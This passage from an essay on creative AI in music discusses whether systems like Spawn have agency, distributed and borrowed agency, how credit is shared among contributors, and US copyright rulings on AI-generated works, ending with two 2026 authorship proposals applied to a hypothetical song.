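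The contrast holds for the cards, but a back-and-forth exchange isn't enough to set creative AI apart from instruments and tools. A violinist also listens and adjusts, and the violin responds differently each time. An echo pedal even returns a changed version of what the musician played.

A better explanation is that Spawn provides more of the story by continually supplying new events. A player can pretend that a violin is sulking when it sounds dull in wet weather, but must invent nearly everything else about its character. If Herndon gives Spawn a slow, smooth melody and gets back a burst of clipped syllables, she can imagine that it was bored. If she then gives it something faster and gets back long, calm notes, she has to revise the story, perhaps deciding that Spawn likes to be contrary. Spawn's output can surprise her within the fiction and contradict her earlier idea of its character,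 which a violin's sound rarely does.

So the fiction is richer because the devices really do differ, much as *Voyager* differs from an ordinary instrument, but that doesn't bring the fiction closer to being true. A novel supports a far richer fiction than a blank notebook, and neither is a person. In *Co-Creative Spaces*, a few random changes made the software a more exciting partner, which gave the musicians more to imagine, but the software still had no ideas.

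### What would make the pretence true

Roberts and Krueger say that treating a system as if it had a mind is a fiction that can help people predict and explain what it does. But on Dennett's account, if those predictions became good enough, the system would have a mind. To keep calling its mind a fiction, Roberts and Krueger need a stricter standard, and their remarks about Spawn suggest one that includes the system having feelings and concerns of its own.

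It helps to separate the things that people might say about a musical partner, because they don't all require the same standard.

| Remark about a system | What would make it literally true |
|---|---|
| "It left room for the piano." | It detected the piano and played less because of it |
| "It thought the first take was dull." | It compared the takes by some standard of interest and rated the first one low |
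| "It likes folk rhythms." | It keeps returning to them when nobody wants them, and gives up other things to do so |
| "It was hurt when we cut its part." | Cutting the part caused it to feel something unpleasant |

The first remark can already be true of quite simple software, and the second can be true of some AI agents, at least if "thought" means making a judgement and doesn't imply conscious experience. Testing the third would take an experiment like the one with the agent that collected folk rhythms for its user. A band could therefore be speaking literally when it says that its software judged a take, but pretending when it says that the software was hurt.

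Fictionalism is more plausible for Spawn than for AI in general, because Herndon did the selecting herself. To say that Spawn preferred one take to another would have been make-believe, but the same remark about an agent that compares its own drafts may be a literal description of what it did.

The last remark is the hardest to check. If asked how it felt about losing its part, the agent might well write a moving complaint. But a language model can learn how to write one from the many complaints people have written about being left out. The answer would make the fiction much more vivid, but it would be weak evidence that the agent was hurt.

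## Shared agency and the division of credit

Sceptics usually argue that a creative AI is like a violin because neither has agency, but someone could also argue that they are alike because both have it. The archaeologist Lambros Malafouris argues that materials in general have agency, using the example of a potter at a wheel.

When a potter presses clay, the clay resists or gives way, and the potter's fingers adjust. According to Bown's *Attributing Creative Agency* (2015), Malafouris thinks nobody can neatly trace cause and effect in one direction, from the hands to the clay, and concludes that "there is no way that human and material agency can be disentangled". Bown reads him as saying that it is more accurate to say the temporary combination of potter, wheel and clay made the pot than to say the potter made it *with* the wheel and clay.

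On the distributed view, agency belongs to a network of people and things, not to any one member. This applies to a violinist as much as to someone using a song generator. When a note starts to scrape, the violinist eases the bow almost without thinking, so the player and the violin affect each other. If agency belongs only to such networks, neither a violin nor a song generator has agency by itself, but each can be part of a network that does.

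### Islands of creativity

Bown thinks computational creativity researchers have ignored this idea when evaluating their systems. He criticises what he calls the "islands of creativity" view, which treats one person or one computer as the sole originator of a work. Researchers know that Beethoven had teachers, patrons and an orchestra, but they still tend to ask whether a program is creative as if it worked alone.

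Bown draws partly on the psychologist Dean Simonton's research on scientists. More active scientists had more successes but also more failures, in about the same ratio. Different people have also often made the same discovery independently. Simonton infers that the person who succeeds may not have used a better creative process than the others, and that the state of the field matters more. This is plausible for science but less convincing for music, because nobody else would have written the Fifth Symphony if Beethoven had given up composing.

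Bown's alternative is "dynamic analysis", which describes how a work came about as a timeline. For each stage, the researcher notes which people and things were acting together, who or what influenced whom, and what counts as the output. His first example is the violin's f-shaped sound holes. Nia and colleagues (2015) found evidence that they evolved over generations of violin making, roughly like this:

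1. Apprentices copied their masters' violins with small variations that were not attempts to make the instrument louder.
2. Workshops whose violins happened to be louder earned more and grew, while those with quieter violins shrank.

The f shape has a long edge for its area, which amplifies the sound. If this account is right, the shape had no single designer, and perhaps no designer in the usual sense. Bown admits it is hard to tell whether a particular maker's change was a lucky variation or a deliberate improvement.

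The second example is a concert at Cafe Oto in London in June 2014, where the drummer Paul Hession improvised with a live algorithm by Arne Eigenfeldt. Bown suggests that the full history of such a performance might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Who or what has influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The designer listens to recordings of the musician | The musician influences the system |
| 2 | The designer repeatedly tries out and changes the system | The system influences the designer |
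| 3 | Designer, system and musician rehearse | The system influences the musician |
| 4 | System and musician perform | Each can influence the other |

A timeline like this can correct mistakes about what a system did by itself. Suppose the designer built the software while listening to Hession's recordings, and it answers him with a rhythm that suits him perfectly. The audience might credit the software with good musical judgement, but some of that judgement came from the designer and some of the style came from Hession.

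### The goalkeeper and the ball

The history of the violin's f-holes shows that an instrument's design can come from many people, none of whom planned it. A song generator's style likewise comes from the musicians in its training data, who did not plan it, so such scattered origins do not set AI apart from the violin. But this history covers only the violin's design, not its use in performance. It therefore does not show that a violin does anything in a concert comparable to what Eigenfeldt's software does at stage 4.

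Only a team can win a football match, but that doesn't mean that every player contributes the same thing or that the ball is a player. Similarly, someone can accept that a network of people and technology made a piece of music and still ask what each member did.

In the pottery example, the potter may notice that the wall is getting too thin for a vase and decide to make a bowl. The clay affects this decision, but it doesn't compare the two options. The test of holding a player's part fixed also separates some networks from others. *Voyager* may begin something new while a trombonist repeats the same phrase, whereas clay under steady pressure will only settle into a shape or collapse.

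Malafouris's supporters could object that this test breaks up the interaction they are talking about. A recorded trombonist can't respond, so the test no longer measures a duet. That is true, but taking an interaction apart can still be informative. If two singers sound out of tune together, having each sing alone may reveal which of them is flat.

Bown himself worries that thinking in networks may make "useable categories disappear to dust". He imagines explaining the Fifth Symphony by a network of Beethoven, piano, pen, church, king and orchestra, and says that researchers should not pursue this if it has no practical value. He also writes that it is "not burningly evident" that his own timeline for the concert matters. The worry is justified if researchers stop once they have identified a network, since every song has one behind it. It is less serious if the timeline also records which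 members of the network made choices, because the old categories then become useful again as descriptions of what the members do. Bown and colleagues' earlier continuum from passive to active things also allowed for this.

### Two AI instruments that feed back

Musicians who play AI instruments have also described agency as shared. *Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship* (Wang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a duo in which Yichen Wang and Charles Martin each play an instrument of their own making. Wang's instrument, Sù, passes sound through a neural network and feeds the result back in. Martin's instrument, Agentier, does something similar with gestures, using a network he trained on recordings of himself moving eight controls. When he pauses for a tenth of a second, the network takes over and changes the synthesizer's notes and settings.

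The duo recorded five performances in November and December 2025, 87 minutes of music in all. Each player wrote about them separately, and then the two discussed their accounts. In the early discussions, Wang described feeling in control when Sù's sound was changing, while Martin described feeling in control when Agentier's was stable. By the fifth performance they had swapped positions. They also disagreed about a sparse passage eight minutes into the fourth performance, which Martin heard as tightly controlled and Wang heard as a moment when they had handed some of their agency to the instruments.

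Wang and Martin had planned to ask when the instruments were leading and when they were responding. They gave up this division because it didn't match their experience, and came to think of agency as a spectrum that players learn to navigate. They conclude that control and agency arise in the relationship between performer and instrument rather than belonging to either one.

The swap is good evidence that the *feeling* of control depends on the relationship. The equipment stayed the same from the second performance onwards, so it was probably the players' expectations that changed. But it is weaker evidence about agency, because a player can feel more or less in control of an instrument that behaves exactly as before. The study also covers only two people, who built the instruments and analysed their own playing.

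Wang and Martin's accounts of their techniques suggest that the instruments differ in ways the relationship doesn't explain. Sù tended to fade away, and Wang called it passive. She revived it with bursts of noise, which the duo call "injection". Agentier tended to veer in new directions. Martin restrained it by tapping almost constantly on a touchpad, which he said "effectively stops the RNN [its neural network] from interrupting". The duo call this "funnelling".

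Wang and colleagues see injection and funnelling as two forms of the same skill of keeping an instrument in a productive state. That seems right, but the players needed opposite techniques because their instruments behave differently when left alone. Agentier starts moving its own controls, whereas Sù needs some sound to work on, though its feedback may then keep the sound going. A violin falls silent soon after the bow leaves the string. The relationship between player and instrument results partly from these differences, so it can't replace them.

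### Borrowed agency

Even if creative agency is spread across a network, people still have to decide who gets the credit. One answer is that a creative AI deserves none because any agency it shows comes from people. Programmers built it, others chose the music it learned from, and a user told it what to make.

The legal scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, quoted in Mukherjee and Chang's *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), give a strong version of this argument. They write that a computer scientist who manages to reduce creativity to logic has written instructions that simulate human creativity and commanded a computer to follow them, but has not produced any new machine creativity. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, extends the idea to systems that learn. Their output may seem to have a direction, but Cao calls this "derived intentionality" because it comes from training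 data, system design and human feedback, not from purposes that the system has and understands.

Mukherjee and Chang reply that Ginsburg and Budiardjo's description suits older software. The programmers of a modern system don't write down how to be creative, because the system learns this from examples and feedback. AI agents also have what Mukherjee and Chang call "fluid agency":

- They choose their steps partly at random, and small differences early on can lead to very different results.
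- They respond to a request in the light of everything that came before it.
- They adapt to a user's preferences, including ones the user never stated.

An AI-generated song may surprise the programmers, the people who chose the training data and the user. It seems odd to say that the agency behind a melody is borrowed from people who did not foresee the melody.

The reply doesn't refute the borrowed-agency argument, because something can be both unforeseen and derived. A map may show a short cut that its cartographer never noticed, but only because the cartographer drew the streets. For the same reason, Turing's observation that machines often surprised him did not refute Lovelace.

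But this argument has a gap too, because where an ability came from doesn't settle whose it is now. As Kyle Jennings observed, people also form their styles from other people's work. The cartographer's map differs from people because it never does anything with what it shows. Anyone who likens an AI agent to the map rather than to a songwriter needs to identify something the agent lacks today, such as goals of its own, and not only cite its history.

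A successful reply would not give the machine any credit either. If Paul and Stokes are right that praise requires a responsible agent, and the software isn't one, then nobody may deserve credit for the part of a melody that nobody foresaw.

### Five claims to one song

Even if all the credit belongs to people, it isn't obvious which people. *Co-creation and ownership for AI radio* (Gordon, Mahari and colleagues, 2022) describes Artificial.fm, a website the researchers built around Jukebox, an OpenAI model that needed about 20 hours to generate 20 seconds of music. Local musicians supplied short openings, and Jukebox continued them in a chosen genre and the style of a chosen artist. Listeners rated the songs, and the researchers planned to use the ratings to steer later songs. By July 2021, 40 people had given 522 ratings of 71 songs.

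The researchers found at least five possible claimants to each song: the musician who supplied the opening, the artists whose recordings trained Jukebox, the people who built the website, the listeners who rated the music, and the AI.

They compare several of the claimants to photographers. In 1884 the US Supreme Court decided that a photographer can be the author of a photograph, as the "mastermind" behind it. The website's builders might be masterminds in this sense. But perhaps the listeners are the photographers, since their preferences guide the music. In that case the builders are more like camera makers, who have no claim to other people's photographs. The AI might be a photographer too, because it selects a few expressions from a huge number of possibilities, or it might be only a sophisticated camera.

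The comparison with photography can't settle which claimant deserves credit, because anyone who uses it must first decide who plays which role. It also overstates the listeners' contribution. Giving a song four out of five for danceability is more like visiting an exhibition than taking a photograph, which involves choosing where to stand and when to press the shutter.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that everyone involved could share ownership, either through a cooperative or through digital tokens. They acknowledge that neither method determines how large each share should be. The kind of timeline Bown proposes would help establish what each person did, but it wouldn't determine the shares either. Even if we know that a listener's rating led to a livelier chorus, we still have to decide whether the listener should get a tenth of the royalties or a thousandth.

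### Where US copyright draws the line

US copyright law avoids much of this problem by requiring a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged the requirement with *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by a system he called the Creativity Machine. His application to the Copyright Office listed the machine as the only author and himself as the owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The Office refused to register the picture.

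Thaler sued, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that the Copyright Act requires every work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026), so the appeals court's decision stands. According to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), the Supreme Court could still consider the requirement in a later case.

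Most people who make songs with AI want the copyright for themselves and not for the software. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report, which Mukherjee and Chang quote, that prompts alone "do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user the author of the output. The Office reasoned that prompts convey ideas, and copyright protects only the particular way someone expresses an idea. A user who asks for a rap song about flying dinosaurs has supplied an idea, while the software has supplied the words and the beat. Some commenters thought there might be exceptions for prompts so detailed that the user's own expression is perceptible in the result.

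The Office does protect the parts that a person wrote. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with the image generator Midjourney. In 2023 the Office registered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the text and pictures, but excluded the pictures themselves. By the same reasoning, someone who gives a song generator her own lyrics has copyright in the lyrics but perhaps not in the tune.

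Jason Allen is challenging this position in court. He used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and said it took at least 624 prompts and revisions. The Office asked him to give up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated, and refused to register the picture when he declined. He sued in 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compared his use of AI to the use of a camera, and that the Office answered in January 2026 that he was claiming expression Midjourney had created. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still before the federal court in July, and there appears to have been no ruling since. The report's view of prompts therefore remains the Office's policy, but the court could reject it.

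The Copyright Office rejected Thaler's application because a machine can't be an author, and it opposes Allen's because Midjourney, not Allen, created the expression. These positions are consistent, and together they leave Midjourney's output without an author. But the case against Allen depends on the software having determined much of the picture, which is one of the things people mean when they say that AI is more than a tool.

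### Two proposals from 2026

Mukherjee and Chang think the Office's approach will fail as people work more closely with AI agents, because it requires someone to separate the human parts of a work from the machine's. Suppose a songwriter and an agent pass a tune back and forth for two weeks, each adapting to the other. Even someone with a complete log of every version might not be able to tell whether the agent's best idea was its own or came from the songwriter's hints.

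They propose a principle called *functional equivalence*. When people have kept reasonable records and still can't separate the contributions, the law should treat human and machine contributions alike and give the rights to the person who organised the work. This person would have to:

1. identify themselves as the one who started and directed the work
2. be ready to show records, such as prompts, edits and the model they used
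3. certify that they reviewed and approved the final version.

An opponent could overturn the claim with clear evidence that the machine generated the work without meaningful human direction. Mukherjee and Chang stress that they are not saying people and machines are morally equal. The machine would get no rights, and they defend the rule mainly because courts could apply it.

But the rule needs some of the same distinctions they want to avoid. They object that separate rules for separable and inseparable works would lead to disputes about which is which. Their own presumption applies only when the contributions are inseparable, so a court would still have to decide whether they are. They also reject tests of "meaningful control" as unworkable, yet their presumption fails if there was no "meaningful human orchestration". The proposal could still be useful, because courts often apply vague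 standards, but it avoids fewer of these difficulties than it seems to.

The proposal may not apply to simple song generators either. Mukherjee and Chang say that image generators such as DALL-E lack fluid agency because they always respond to a prompt by making an image, and everyone's role remains clear. A program that turns each prompt into a song seems similar. Functional equivalence matters more for agents that remember earlier sessions and change their approach.

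Cao starts from a different question, which is what makes a work someone's own. Cao adapts the idea of *meaningful human control*, which researchers developed for the safety of automated systems. In its original form it requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and requires that there be someone who understands the system and can answer for what it does. Cao thinks creative work needs more, because artists often discover their reasons along the way. The person's reasons must meet four conditions:

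- They can form and change during the work, for instance when the AI produces something unexpected.
- The person considers these changes and accepts or rejects them, though not necessarily in words.
- The reasons actually alter what happens next, and are not just explanations added afterwards.
- The person can reject the direction the system is taking and start one that it never offered.

When someone asks for a cat in boots and gets one, the system's default style may have determined everything else about the result. Cao warns that a system can also learn what a user liked in the past and keep supplying it, until the user has little chance to develop new reasons. A musician's past liking for slow choruses, for example, doesn't explain why a particular song needs one.

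Suppose two songwriters have identical logs, which show that each listened to four melodies and kept the last. One kept it because it made her lyric sound less self-pitying, and she would otherwise have kept looking. The other was tired and would have kept anything. Functional equivalence treats them alike because it relies on records and approval. On Cao's account, only the first has a good claim to the melody as her own creative work.

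This is a more convincing account of authorship, but a judge could hardly use it, since the tired songwriter can invent a good reason later. Cao offers it mainly as a set of questions for artists to ask themselves, such as why they are keeping this melody and not another, and says that meeting the conditions is not enough to establish authorship. The two proposals compete less than they first appear to, because Cao's describes what the evidence would have to show, while the other is a rule for assigning rights when that evidence is lacking.

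### Dividing one song

Suppose Mara writes a lyric about her brother leaving home and works on the music with an AI agent. She hums a tune, the agent alters it, and she rejects several versions as too cheerful. One version has an unexpected pause before the last line, so she rewrites the line to suit it. After two weeks, nobody can say who came up with the melody. The agent then writes a bass line in one go, and Mara accepts it without listening closely. The views discussed here would divide the credit roughly like this:

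| View | Lyric | Melody | Bass line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed agency | Mara and the agent, whose pause changed the last line | Mara and the agent together | The whole network, with Mara doing little |
| Borrowed agency | Mara | Mara, the developers and the musicians in the training data | Mostly the developers and those musicians |
| US Copyright Office | Mara | Mara, for any parts she can show she wrote | Nobody |
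| Functional equivalence | Mara | Mara, if she kept records and approved the song | Mara, unless it counts as the machine's work alone |
| Meaningful human control | Mara | Mara, because her reasons shaped it | Not Mara, unless she had a reason to keep it |

The views differ most on the bass line, where Mara did least. The Copyright Office's view and functional equivalence concern who may stop others from copying the song, while distributed agency concerns how the song came to exist. Mara could therefore own the entire melody even if she would never have thought of the pause.

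Listeners might divide the credit differently again. Epstein and colleagues found that describing an AI as an artist made people see the human artist as less responsible, so Mara's share could depend on how she describes the agent in interviews.

### Agency without authorship

In every row of the table, the agent alters a tune, adds a pause and writes a bass line. Whether it chose the pause for a reason depends on how it works, not on who owns the melody.

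US copyright law sometimes assigns authorship to someone other than the person who did the creative work. If a composer writes a jingle as part of her job at an advertising agency, the agency is legally its author. She may still have chosen every note, so her lack of legal authorship doesn't show that she lacked agency.

Mukherjee and Chang also separate agency from credit. They think AI agents have partial agency, over how to do a task but not why, and they would still give all the rights to people. They do argue that an AI can't be a joint author partly because it can't form the required intention, though they connect this to its lack of legal personhood and consciousness. Under the functional definition of intention that Ward and colleagues use, a program that plays softly so that a singer can be heard does intend something, even though no court would recognise it as a person.

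Legal recognition would be equally poor evidence *for* agency, because countries have treated the same system differently. Thaler also applied for patents that named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. Patent offices and courts in the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom rejected the applications. South Africa, which grants patents without examining whether the invention deserves one, accepted the one filed there.
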